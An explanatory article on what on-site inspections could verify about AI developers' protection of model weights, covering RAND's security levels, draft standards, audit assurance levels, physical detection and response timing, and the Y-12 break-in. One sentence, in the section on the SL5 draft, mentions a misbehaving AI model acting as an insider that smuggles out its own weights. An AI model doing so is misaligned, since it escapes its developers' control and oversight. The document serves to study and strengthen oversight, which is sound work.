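# What on-site inspection can verify about a training facility's weight security

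## Model weights, security levels and inspection visits

On-site inspection of weight security is a proposed form of AI oversight in which outside inspectors would visit a data center that trains a powerful AI model and check how well its operators protect the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that hold its abilities. Weight security means protecting them from being copied or removed by outsiders or staff. No international body inspects weight security today. The idea draws on arms control, where inspectors have counted warheads and put seals on nuclear material for decades, and on the rules governments follow for buildings where they keep secrets.

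### What a thief gains

A modern AI model is a large mathematical function. Its designers fix the structure, called the architecture, and leave a huge number of values to be set by training. Training feeds data through the function and repeatedly makes small adjustments to these values until the outputs improve. The developer then saves the values as a set of files, called the weights. Anyone who has the weights, knows the architecture and owns suitable computers can run the model as well as its developer can.

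*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organization RAND, explains the economic motive for stealing weights. They combine the results of everything costly in making a model: the computing, the training data and the improvements in method. Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, which RAND cites, put the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million. RAND estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, about three quarters of a word). These prices are two years old, but the motive depends on the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running one, which is enormous. A thief also needs the model's architecture, but that is a much smaller secret, which an engineer could memorize and which it may be possible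 to infer from the weights.

A stolen copy of a model's weights runs without the developer's restrictions and monitoring, and the developer cannot recall it. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Models that a developer publishes on purpose don't raise this problem, because guarding one copy of a file is pointless when anyone can download it.

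The know-how behind a model is also worth stealing, and a company could lose it even if its weights were perfectly safe. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a companion study, covers this know-how and lists 44 ways to attack it.

### Why no count can reveal a theft

Nuclear inspectors work with a quantity that theft changes. A plant that handles plutonium keeps a ledger, and at intervals its operator takes a physical inventory, which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check with measurements of their own. The comparison yields a figure called material unaccounted for:

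material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

Suppose a plutonium plant starts the period with 100 kilograms, receives 40 and ships 30. It should then hold 110. If the measured amount is 102, 8 kilograms are missing, which is the amount of plutonium the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb. At real plants the figures never balance exactly, because material sticks in pipes and scales have errors. At a large plant, the errors can add up to a worrying amount. But missing material still leaves a shortfall, and better instruments make it easier to detect.

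The same equation cannot detect the theft of weights by copying, because copying removes nothing. A facility that held twelve authorized copies before a theft still holds twelve afterwards, and every file has the same size, contents and digital fingerprint. The equation returns zero whether or not a thief copied the weights, so no improvement in measurement would help.

Counting copies is still useful. RAND lists spare, less secure copies among the ways to get around a main security system, and it calls moving all copies onto a few monitored systems a critical step even at a modest level of security. A count shows how many places the operator has to guard, but not whether someone has already accessed one of them.

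A theft may leave traces, such as an odd flow of data, a log entry, or a person in a room where he had no business. RAND expected the size of frontier models, which run to terabytes, to make illicit copying easier to notice or block. But someone has to look for the traces, and skilled attackers work hard to leave none. According to RAND, most of the groups known as advanced persistent threats stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of never became public. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that nothing was stolen, since an operator can sincerely report no losses and be wrong.

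Some thefts do not require access to the weight files. In model distillation, an attacker sends a model many questions and trains a smaller model on the answers. RAND counts this as an attack on weights, although the attacker never copies them and guards at the facility cannot prevent it.

Inspectors therefore cannot establish that only the host (the facility's operator together with the state that admits the inspectors) still has the weights. They can examine how hard it would be to copy the weights and how likely an attempt would be to set off an alarm, both of which depend on who is trying.

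### The five security levels

RAND's 2024 study introduced the security scale that most later work uses. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes by the resources and skill behind an operation. Each class has all the abilities of the class below it. A security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs to withstand the matching class.

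| Level | Attacks a system should likely withstand | Who might mount them |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and more experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Individual professionals, and capable groups when the target is a low priority |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
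| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can run such operations more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most cyber-capable institutions | The best-resourced states, which mount such operations infrequently |

To decide what each level requires, the RAND team listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, tampering with equipment before delivery, armed break-in and military takeover. Experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker. The team then assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the vector it guards against. Experts rated eight vectors as likely infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for one or both of the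 stronger ones, which is part of why the step from SL3 to SL4 costs so much. Each level adds to the measures of the levels below it. At SL2, a data center has guards and logs its visitors. At SL3, staff also routinely sweep the premises for unauthorized devices. At SL4, nobody may bring a device near the machines that hold the weights, and hardware limits how fast data can leave those machines.

The scores deserve some caution. The experts mostly agreed about digital break-ins, but their answers varied widely on physical access, supply chains, human spies and the capture of stray signals from equipment, which are the threats an on-site inspector might hope to assess. They also agreed less about strong attackers than about weak ones. The RAND team suspected that its estimates were too low, because nobody can score an attack method that remains secret.

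The scale has another limit for an international body. Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign government working in secret. A developer would find it much harder to protect weights from local intelligence services willing to use state power on their own soil. The attacker most capable of stealing the weights may therefore be part of the government hosting the inspectors.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a post in an online newsletter, places frontier AI companies at roughly SL3, which would leave them vulnerable to attacks by capable states. Outsiders have little evidence to test this estimate against. Security teams hold details that, as RAND acknowledged, they cannot responsibly publish, which is one argument for on-site inspection.

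### Standards an inspector could use in 2026

Inspectors need something like a list, with each item specific enough that two of them would reach the same verdict. RAND did not write its 2024 benchmarks for inspectors. It described them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and said that judging whether a real system meets a level is challenging and even controversial. Several organizations have since moved toward such a list.

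RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on August 25, 2026, is the most usable list of controls but also the least ambitious. It sets out 262 controls, each a single security measure such as a door lock, an alarm or a rule that two people must be present. RAND adapted them from Special Publication 800-53, the general catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and aimed them at 31 attack vectors that it rates as highly feasible. RAND expects a developer to be able to put them in place, in steps, within six to 12 months. The framework would give an inspector many items to check, but it is designed for attacks by organized criminals and insiders. Meeting all 262 controls would not show how well a facility could withstand a determined intelligence service.

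The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, works at the other end of the scale. It brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is version 0.1, dated March 2026. The draft describes an adversary comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on the task with a budget of up to $1 billion. The target is a company close to automating AI research itself, whose models a rival state would badly want. The draft proposes cutting the training network off from all outside networks and housing it in buildings that follow part of the US standard for rooms that hold top intelligence secrets.

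The draft has gaps as a standard for inspection, most of which it acknowledges. It is an overlay on the same NIST catalog, so it shows what SL5 adds or changes and has to be read alongside the rest of the catalog. It covers only requirements with long lead times, such as construction and hardware purchases, because a developer that wants SL5 by 2028 or 2029 has to start on those now. According to the draft, SL5 also requires many other controls, which later revisions will map. A facility could therefore comply with every line of version 0.1 and still fall well short of SL5. The draft also leaves some fundamental questions open, including whether private companies can vet their own staff well enough without government help and whether anyone can secure a long-distance link between two sites against a top state attacker. It treats a misbehaving AI model as a possible insider that might smuggle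 out its own weights, but this version contains no measures specific to that threat.

Under the American intelligence standard, a government office accredits a secure facility, but Thiergart and colleagues give that role to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. That may suit a voluntary standard. Under a treaty, it would amount to the host certifying itself, so an international inspecting body would have to replace the provision.

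NIST has begun work on guidance for AI data centers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), Special Publication 800-239, is an initial public draft dated July 27, 2026, with comments due September 25. It responds to a call in the US government's AI Action Plan for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. Its use is voluntary for private organizations. The draft divides the computing side of a data center into four zones (computation, storage, outside access and management) and compares the threats in each with those facing scientific supercomputers. It lists model theft among the major threats.

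Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to a separate initiative. They describe the draft as groundwork for later guidelines, so it contains analysis and basic recommendations but not the pass-or-fail requirements an inspector would want. A legal commentary on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, notes that earlier NIST publications, including the 800-53 catalog, became binding on federal contractors, and says this one may also be written into procurement rules.

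An inspecting body could also cite many older, general standards for information security. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* examines a range of them, including NIST's cybersecurity framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, as they apply to a data center with one owner and one tenant that trains frontier models. The inspecting body would first have to choose a target security level. For SL4, the level meant to protect against routine operations by capable states, RAND's 2024 benchmarks remain the main text.

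### A body that reviews the plan before the training run

The inspections would be part of an approval process. A developer that wanted to train a model above some threshold would apply to an international body, and its application would include a plan for protecting the weights. The plan would state what level of attacker the developer means to withstand, where copies of the weights will be stored, who may access them and what controls will limit that access. The body would review the plan, send inspectors to compare it with the facility, and then approve the training run, refuse it or ask for changes.

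No international body has the power to demand a security plan for model weights, and no treaty gives inspectors the right to enter a data center and check one. There are only proposals, and most of them address a different question from what inspectors could verify about weight security.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect violations of a future agreement, focusing on unauthorized training runs and unauthorized data centers. One is on-site inspection of data centers, for which the paper lists seven things inspectors might look at. Five concern chips and computing power. Inspectors would compare chip identifiers with the declared inventory, read the chips' activity logs, check total computing power against an agreed ceiling, confirm that the site uses only approved chip models, and look for tampering. The other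 two are records of large training runs and security measures. The paper covers security measures in a single line, which says that inspectors would verify that the site has implemented the required security protocols. It does not specify which protocols, what evidence would count, or how an inspector would test them.

They briefly return to security when describing visits to AI developers, where inspectors would assess the safety culture and interview key staff about security concerns. This may be the more promising of the two suggestions, since an employee can mention an alarm that everybody has learned to ignore, which a walk through the machine room would not reveal.

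Their precedents, like their checklist, suit chips better than weights. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 18 on-site inspections a year, in which inspectors mostly counted items such as the warheads on a deployed missile. IAEA seals carry unique identifiers and show whether someone has opened or moved a container of nuclear material. Both methods work well for chips, because a chip is a physical object with a location and a number, and inspectors can check whether it is still there. Neither method works for weights, for the reason shown by the plutonium calculation.

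The two tasks also involve hosts with different motives. Wasil and colleagues assume a party that is actively hiding something, and a developer with undeclared chips has strong reason to hide them. A developer with weak security still wants to prevent theft because its weights are very valuable to it, but its interests differ from the inspectors' on how much money and time to spend. RAND judged in 2024 that adequate protection would require much more investment than companies were on course to make, and a developer in a race may prefer to accept a risk whose worst consequences would fall on other people. An inspector of weight security would more often find shortcuts than a deliberate scheme, though a host that wants the inspector's approval has a motive to hide shortcuts too.

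Later work has gone further into verifying computation. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues mainly study how one state could prove to another that it follows rules about what its computers do. They think states could verify such rules for data centers within a few years of serious effort. One scheme would require purpose-built verification hardware in the data centers, plus a separate center that both sides have checked, where they can run computations without exposing secrets. They come closest to the inspection of weight security when they discuss agreements under which one state gives AI knowledge to another and would want to verify that the receiver safeguards it. Far more effort has gone into proving what a computer has calculated than into the separate problem of proving that nobody could have stolen the result.

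### Kinds of visit

Proposals and treaties provide for several kinds of inspection, and much of what a visit can show depends on how much notice the host gets. In an announced visit, the host knows the date well in advance, often by weeks or months. In a short-notice visit, the host learns the date a day or a few days ahead, which is enough time to tidy up but hardly enough to rebuild anything. In an unannounced visit, the host learns of the inspection only when the inspectors arrive, or hours before. A challenge inspection is one that a party to an agreement demands because it suspects a violation, and it normally comes at short notice too. A resident inspector works at the site permanently or for long stretches, so the host has no arrival to prepare for.

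Wasil and colleagues mention three of these possibilities for data centers: periodic inspections, challenge inspections modeled on those of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and the continuous presence of inspectors. They cite START I, the predecessor of New START, which provided for continuous monitoring of particular facilities. They do not say whether the periodic inspections would be announced.

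The timing of an inspection matters less for counting chips than for checking security. Racks holding tens of thousands of processors are slow to move, so a count is good evidence of how many were there the day before. But staff can close a door they normally prop open just before inspectors arrive. Guo and Tomlinson describe a related problem with audits in general. Traditional audits rely on "point-in-time snapshots", while an AI data center changes constantly, with frequent model updates and data spread over many stores. They call for automated, real-time logging wherever anyone or anything accesses the data.

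## Whether a control exists, works and would stop a thief

An inspector who reports that a control is in place could mean that it exists (presence), that it works when tested (operation), or that it would stop the attacker it is meant to stop (effectiveness). Inspectors can often confirm presence in minutes, but they cannot see much of what determines effectiveness.

Inspectors can see whether there is a security camera outside a room whose servers hold the weights. To check that it works, they can walk past it and ask to see the recording, or ask for footage from a night they choose. The camera will stop a thief only if somebody sees him on the screen, realizes that he doesn't belong there, and sends guards who arrive before he has copied the files. If nobody watches the footage live, it may help the police afterwards, but it won't prevent the theft.

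A facility can meet a written standard for cameras without anyone watching them. myctrl.tools' *PE-6(3) Video Surveillance* reproduces the relevant control from NIST's 800-53 catalog. The control requires an organization to film certain areas, review the recordings at intervals and keep them for a set period. The organization chooses the areas, intervals and period, so a monthly review would be enough, and under the accompanying guidance nobody has to monitor the video. In an older edition of the catalog, reproduced in csf.tools' *PE-6*, monitoring alarms and surveillance equipment is a separate requirement. An inspector's checklist therefore needs both requirements, but meeting both doesn't establish that guards would arrive in time.

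US government practice calls for assessing all three claims. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) has assessors determine whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". Correct implementation requires slightly more than existence, since a camera pointed at the ceiling exists but isn't implemented correctly.

### Looking, asking and testing

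NIST's *Special Publication 800-53A*, the catalog's companion volume, explains how to assess the controls. NIST (2022) updated it to match the catalog's current edition, but the 2014 version already contains the basic scheme of three methods. Assessors examine, which covers reading documents, inspecting equipment and observing people at work. They interview staff. They also test a device or procedure by running it under set conditions and comparing what happens with what should happen.

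Examination gives good evidence that a control exists. It also gives some evidence that the control has worked in the past, because a working system leaves records, but the host keeps those records and could have altered them. Interviews fill in what documents leave out, such as who responds to an alarm at night. Because the answers come from the host's employees, they are better evidence against a claim than for it. For example, a guard who recites the correct procedure shows only that he knows it, but if he admits that he silences a faulty sensor, inspectors have strong evidence of a problem.

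Testing a control gives the most direct evidence that it works. A test is evidence that the control would stop a thief only to the extent that it resembles a real attack. Inspectors who walk past a camera show that it films people who aren't trying to avoid it. A force-on-force exercise, in which a mock attacking team tries to defeat the guards, is closer to a real attack.

NIST's scheme breaks each control into small statements that an assessor can judge true or false. The 2014 version has seven for backups. Three concern whether the organization has defined how often to back up various kinds of information, three whether it makes backups that often, and one whether it protects the backups where it stores them. An inspector of weight security would care mainly about the last statement, because each backup of the weights is another copy a thief could steal. A facility could satisfy the other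 six and still leave its backups unprotected.

Assessors also have to decide how many items to check and how deeply to check each one. NIST largely leaves both decisions to the organization that owns the system, which an international body could not do. The number of items matters because visits are short. In December 2019 the Defense Contract Management Agency (2020), part of the US Defense Department, spent four days on a "High Confidence" on-site assessment of RAND's corporate office, checking it against the cybersecurity clause in defense contracts. If inspectors at a data center had time to test a random 40 of the 262 controls in RAND's SL3 framework, and five of the 262 didn't work, they would have about a 57 percent chance of finding at least one of the five and less than one chance in 10,000 of finding them all. They could improve on this by concentrating on the controls that matter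 most, provided the host couldn't guess which ones they would pick.

NIST warns that an assessment may take a component offline or cause a fault, so a host in the middle of an expensive training run has a legitimate reason to refuse some tests. The inspectors then have to rely on documents and interviews instead.

### The argument for approving a facility

To approve a training run, the international body would need what NIST calls an assurance case: a body of evidence organized into an argument that some claim about a system holds. For a facility that holds model weights, the argument would go like this:

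1. The controls that the plan requires are present.
2. Each of them works.
3. They work together.
4. They are a match for the attacker that the developer means to withstand.
5. All of this will still be true next month.
6. Therefore the weights are secure against that attacker.

The conclusion depends on all five premises, so small doubts add up. If inspectors were 90 percent sure of each premise, and the doubts were independent, they should be only 59 percent sure that all five are true.

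A visit can provide good evidence that controls are present, at least those that inspectors can see in the building they are visiting. But the weights may also be stored elsewhere. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, uses the term "abstraction error" for an audit that is right about the part it covered but wrong about the whole. In one of its examples, a company defends its public service well but leaves its weight storage comparatively exposed. In another, a company has sent custom weights to a data center that a customer controls. Inspectors could find every required control at the training site and still be wrong about how well the developer protects the weights, unless they also had a reliable account of where all the copies are.

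Inspectors have to test a control to find out whether it works, and a visit allows time for only a sample of tests. Laboratories can supply some of the evidence. NIST encourages assessors to reuse the results of product testing, because a laboratory can justify studying a product in depth when it is used in millions of systems. Inspectors can't take a fingerprint reader apart during a visit, but they can check that a laboratory has tested that model and that the reader's settings match the tested ones.

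Controls that pass individual tests can still fail in combination. A door alarm may work and the guards may be alert, but the alarm may ring in a room that is empty at night. Inspectors can look for such gaps by opening the door and timing how long a guard takes to arrive. This test is far more informative than separate checks of the alarm and the guard, but it covers only one route to the weights. To judge the others, inspectors would need to study the design of the whole system and talk to the people responsible for its different parts. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors consider digital systems, computing hardware and company governance together for much the same reason.

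A visit helps least in judging whether a control would stop a given attacker, because most of the relevant facts are not at the facility. Inspectors would need to know what the attacker can do. They could learn some of this from laboratory attacks on the same equipment and from penetration tests, in which skilled hackers try to break in with the owner's permission. For the strongest attackers, much of the evidence is secret intelligence, which the states that hold it may be unwilling to share with an international body.

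A visit also provides little evidence about next month, because guards change jobs, staff alter settings and habits slip. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose assessing slow-moving matters, such as governance and the general state of security, once or twice a year and leaving fast-changing ones to automated monitoring. Each finding would also list the assumptions behind it and lapse when one of them stopped being true. This seems the right design for an approval, though it depends on monitoring that is hard to build. A NIST draft on automated testing of the controls in its catalog describes automated assessment and monitoring as "desired but not easily achieved".

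### Whether compliance amounts to security

A familiar objection to this kind of checking is that an organization can meet every requirement and still be easy to rob, because inspectors confirm that controls exist and everyone then assumes that the controls work and would stop a thief. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), found some support for this. It compared American security rules for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, health records, the electric grid, payment cards and government contractors. One security expert told the researchers that organizations under rigid rules may treat compliance as a box to check and assume that they are then secure.

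The payment card industry's security standard relies partly on outside tools that scan a company's network for weaknesses. Independent evaluations found that some scanners did not consistently detect known flaws, so companies with serious unrepaired weaknesses sometimes received certificates. Requirements also go out of date. A review of the chemical program found that the Department of Homeland Security had not revised its cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade.

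Defenders of checklists reply that many breaches begin with a missing basic control. RAND's case studies support half of this, that basic controls are often missing. In the early years of the US health privacy law, the government mostly relied on health care organizations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread noncompliance, and many organizations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Defense Department also let contractors assess their own cybersecurity. Audits in 2019 found contractors that lacked multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, and that protected sensitive government information poorly.

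These audits show that basic controls are often missing even where the law or a contract requires them. The auditors checked for controls but didn't trace breaches, so the audits don't show that thieves used the gaps. Mitch and colleagues say that recurring incidents, including the widespread theft of health and payment card data, often stemmed from underinvestment in security. That makes the reply plausible, but it doesn't connect particular thefts to particular missing controls.

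RAND's security scale better supports the reply, because on that scale a gap that lets in a criminal gang also lets in an intelligence service. One failed check defeats the argument at any security level unless another control covers the gap, while a passed check shows only that the argument could still be right. Inspections would therefore give the international body much stronger grounds for refusing or delaying a training run than for approving one.

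The inspectors' task depends on how the body writes its requirements. They can check a rule that requires a fence by looking for one, but if a rule requires the facility to deter theft, they have to judge whether its security is effective. The chemical program, whose legal authority expired in 2023, took the second approach. It set 18 performance standards, and regulators reviewed each facility's own plan for meeting them. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that houses dangerous chemicals, where access controls on the building make more sense than a fence around an open campus. This flexibility means that auditors have to decide how much security is enough, and they may disagree. A body that approved each developer's own security plan would face the same difficulty.

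The study's clearest finding on verification is that self-assessment is not enough, because even well-intentioned organizations may fail to meet their obligations without a robust independent check. After the 2019 audits, the Defense Department began to require outside assessments of many contractors. But independent checks need staff. The health privacy rules cover more than a million organizations, so regulators rely on random unannounced audits, breach reports and complaints. Their investigative staff shrank by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, and at one point numbered 60 people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires its licensees to report performance indicators and security events, then focuses inspections on those with repeated or serious problems. An international body would have few enough facilities to visit them all, and would more likely run short of experts than of time.

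Mitch and colleagues could not tell which of these regimes produces the best security, because there is too little public data on how secure the regulated organizations are. They sketch an American regime for AI developers that resembles the approval process discussed here. A developer would register its model, assess itself and submit a security plan. A new government institute would review the plan and carry out an inspection before giving approval. Evidence would also come from incident reports, government penetration tests and protected whistleblowers.

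### How much deception an audit can rule out

Most of the failures in RAND's case studies look like neglect, but an inspector also has to consider that the host may try to mislead them. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which grade an audit by how confident the auditors can be in its conclusions, whereas RAND's security levels grade the facility. The audits would cover a company's overall safety and security, including model theft.

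| Level | Length and access | What the auditors could still miss | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; trials of the model and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; internal records, samples of logs, interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
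| AAL-3, high | Several years; continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring; tampering in the hardware supply chain | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, short-notice inspections, hardware testing | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

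A single visit of a few days would be shorter than even an AAL-1 audit. At AAL-2, auditors still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the areas they sampled are typical. Brundage and colleagues think that a very skeptical party would refuse to rely even on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high. Rival states under a treaty would probably be in that position.

AAL-4 is for such cases, and Brundage and colleagues describe its results as "treaty-grade". Auditors would inspect facilities and interview staff at short notice. They would also test hardware samples to destruction, looking for signs of tampering. Separate teams would check the same claims independently, and whistleblowers could earn a bounty for reporting theft or undeclared computing power.

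In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 at least very difficult. The dates in the table assume that significant investment would begin soon. The cost of the audits themselves is hardly the obstacle, since it is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. They loosely estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

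Short-notice visits are probably feasible too, since American health regulators already carry out unannounced audits. The technology for checking hardware and records is a bigger obstacle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 hardware mechanisms for overseeing AI and concludes that those most needed to verify a treaty are the least mature. One of these is a meter built into each chip to count its calculations. Ansari cites published estimates that developing such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, and that putting them into enough chips would take another four years.

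A chip meter measures how much computing a facility has done, which matters less for weight security than for limits on training. Inspectors could do without it here, but they would still need to know whether anyone had altered the machines that protect the weights or the access logs. Ansari argues that governance hardware need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is the standard nuclear inspectors apply.

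## Barriers, alarms and guards

An intruder with enough time can get through any door or wall, so physical protection depends on timing. Sensors and cameras detect the intruder, barriers delay him, and guards have to reach him before he finishes. Inspectors can check each part separately, but they also need to compare how long the barriers delay an intruder after he is detected with how long the guards take to reach him.

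### Detection, delay and response

Guards arrive in time only if this condition holds:

time the intruder still needs after the first alarm > time to assess the alarm + time for guards to reach him

Suppose a thief sets off the first alarm when he opens the outer door of a data hall. He then needs four minutes to steal the unencrypted drives that hold the weights: 90 seconds to break through an inner door, 60 seconds to find the right racks and 90 seconds to pull out the drives. An operator spends one minute checking on camera whether the alarm is real, and the guards take another four to arrive, so they are a minute too late. Inspectors who checked the inner door and the guards against separate rules could still pass both, because the door may have held for as long as its specification promised and the guards may have met a five-minute limit.

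Guards might still catch a thief on his way out with the drives that hold the weights. If he had sent a copy over a network connection instead, catching him would not get that copy back.

The host could close the gap by detecting the thief earlier, delaying him longer after the alarm, or posting guards closer. A stronger outer door would not help, because the alarm sounds only once that door is open. Inspectors therefore need to know where on each route to the weights the first alarm would sound, and count only the barriers after that point.

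Sensor detection rates can also overstate how many intruders the guards can stop. Suppose a fence sensor detects 80 percent of intruders and a door sensor independently detects 90 percent. A report on the sensors alone would give a combined rate of 98 percent, but if only the fence alarm leaves the guards enough time to respond, they can stop at most 80 percent.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues takes its response times from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the American standard for a SCIF, a room or building accredited to hold the most sensitive US intelligence. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes where secret material is accessible outside locked containers, and within 15 minutes where staff lock it in approved containers before leaving the room empty. The 5-minute limit seems to fit a data hall, because a running server holds weights outside any such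 container. But neither limit specifies how long the barriers must hold, so the guards in the example above would meet the 5-minute limit and still fail to prevent the theft of the weights.

### The break-in at Y-12

In July 2012 a system of this kind failed at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, one of the most heavily protected sites in the United States. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General describes the failure in *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012). Y-12 processes and stores uranium for nuclear weapons, and planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. Before dawn on July 28, three protesters cut through three fences and reached the building that holds the site's highly enriched uranium. Oak Ridge Today (2012) named them as Greg Boertje-Obed, Michael Walli and Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun. According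 to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the watchdog group POGO, they sang and chanted slogans until a single guard arrived about 20 minutes later.

The alarms worked, and guards knew at once that several had gone off, but nobody established why. An officer at a post beside the point of entry checked the area with a camera that could pan, tilt and zoom, although the rules required a fixed one. The camera showed the protesters cutting their way in, but the officer didn't notice them. Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking out of the window or gun port. When the protesters beat on the outer wall with a hammer, guards assumed they were maintenance workers. The guards said workers often turned up at night without warning, while plant officials said there was a process for approving such work. The investigators could not reconcile the two accounts.

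Nobody sent a guard promptly. The first guard to arrive stayed in his vehicle for a while, answering a phone call from a supervisor. He told investigators that he hadn't noticed the intruders until they walked up and surrendered. He didn't draw his weapon or keep it safely out of their reach, and he let them wander and take things from their backpacks. When a supervisor arrived and told him to provide cover while the supervisor put on protective gear, he kept looking elsewhere.

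A fixed camera covering the place where the protesters got into Y-12 had been out of service for about six months. Another device had a feature that would probably have revealed them as soon as they entered the security zone, but it was faulty, and nobody knew for how long. Staff tested such devices only by checking that a feed was coming through, not that every feature worked. Energy Department rules required work on critical equipment to start within 24 hours. The Pantex weapons plant in Texas classed its cameras as critical, but Y-12 did not, so repairs there could wait.

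Instead of making repairs, Y-12 relied on compensatory measures, such as sending a guard to look when an alarm sounded in an area with broken equipment. Federal officials told the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General that they could not press the contractor for repairs while such measures were in place. A senior security official thought that overusing these measures, together with false alarms, may have made the guards complacent. Guards often didn't learn that a device was broken until they tried to use it.

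Barriers and patrols were also weaker than they could have been. During construction, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons sites, dropped plans for an extra delay barrier around the building. Some officials blamed the budget, while another said the building was strong enough without it. After the NNSA told Y-12 to plan for a smaller budget, the guard contractor ended nightly interior patrols. A different contractor ran the alarms and cameras.

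Since at least 2010, contractors and federal overseers had reported that the physical security systems at Y-12 were working as intended. The quarterly federal reports drew on the contractors' self-assessments, and the NNSA based its high ratings on those reports, so several layers of approval rested on the same evidence. Senior officials considered Y-12 one of the better sites in the complex. In May 2012, two months before the break-in, a performance assessment by another Energy Department office correctly found a high probability that the systems would detect intruders, but it covered only the alarms.

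Inspectors might have found many of these problems in a few days, because Y-12 produced a daily list of faulty equipment. Contractor and federal officials received the list, but nobody checked whether the faults, taken together, left an area exposed. At a data center, inspectors could ask for a similar list, see how long each item had been on it, and mark the faults on a floor plan. They would have more trouble predicting how a particular guard would behave during a night shift.

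Y-12 repaired equipment and added fortifications after the break-in, but one repaired camera failed again within days. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General later reported that an inspector visiting the site found a copy of the next day's guard test in the patrol vehicle of the official escorting him. Officials suspended the testing and rewrote the test.

### What inspectors can check in the building

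Thiergart and colleagues apply ICD 705 to "Red Zones", the areas where staff may store or process protected information. How much of ICD 705 applies depends on whether the developer is mainly worried about theft of weights and encryption keys, or also about sabotage and theft of research. The body would have to settle this when it reviewed the security plan, so that inspectors would know which rules the building has to meet.

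The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and they must not open. Many data halls have raised floors and suspended ceilings, so a wall can look complete from inside the room but stop short of the building's structure above the ceiling tiles or below the floor panels. Inspectors can lift the tiles and panels to check. This is slow but easy, and the result is hard to dispute.

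**Utility openings** for air, power and fire suppression must not leave a way through the barrier. Slides from SAME, the Society of American Military Engineers, list steel bars across ducts among the usual measures. A data center may have many openings because it needs far more air and power than an office. Inspectors can check the openings against the building's drawings and look inside the ducts. Any opening missing from the drawings is itself a finding, because the host can't have assessed it.

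**Entry vestibules** are small spaces between two interlocking doors that stop one person from following another in. The SL5 draft requires them at every entrance to and exit from a Red Zone. Each must have sensors that detect a second person and must require more than one proof of identity. Inspectors can try to open the inner door while the outer one is open, and send two people in on one badge. A few attempts at each entrance show whether the vestibule works, but not whether staff usually leave it switched on.

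**Intrusion sensors** must cover every entry point, and motion detectors must cover the space inside. Inspectors can walk through each sensor's area while a colleague in the control room watches for the alarm. After Y-12, they would want to test every feature of a device. They could also ask how often the system has been out of order. American nuclear plants report the availability of their intrusion detection systems to the regulator every quarter.

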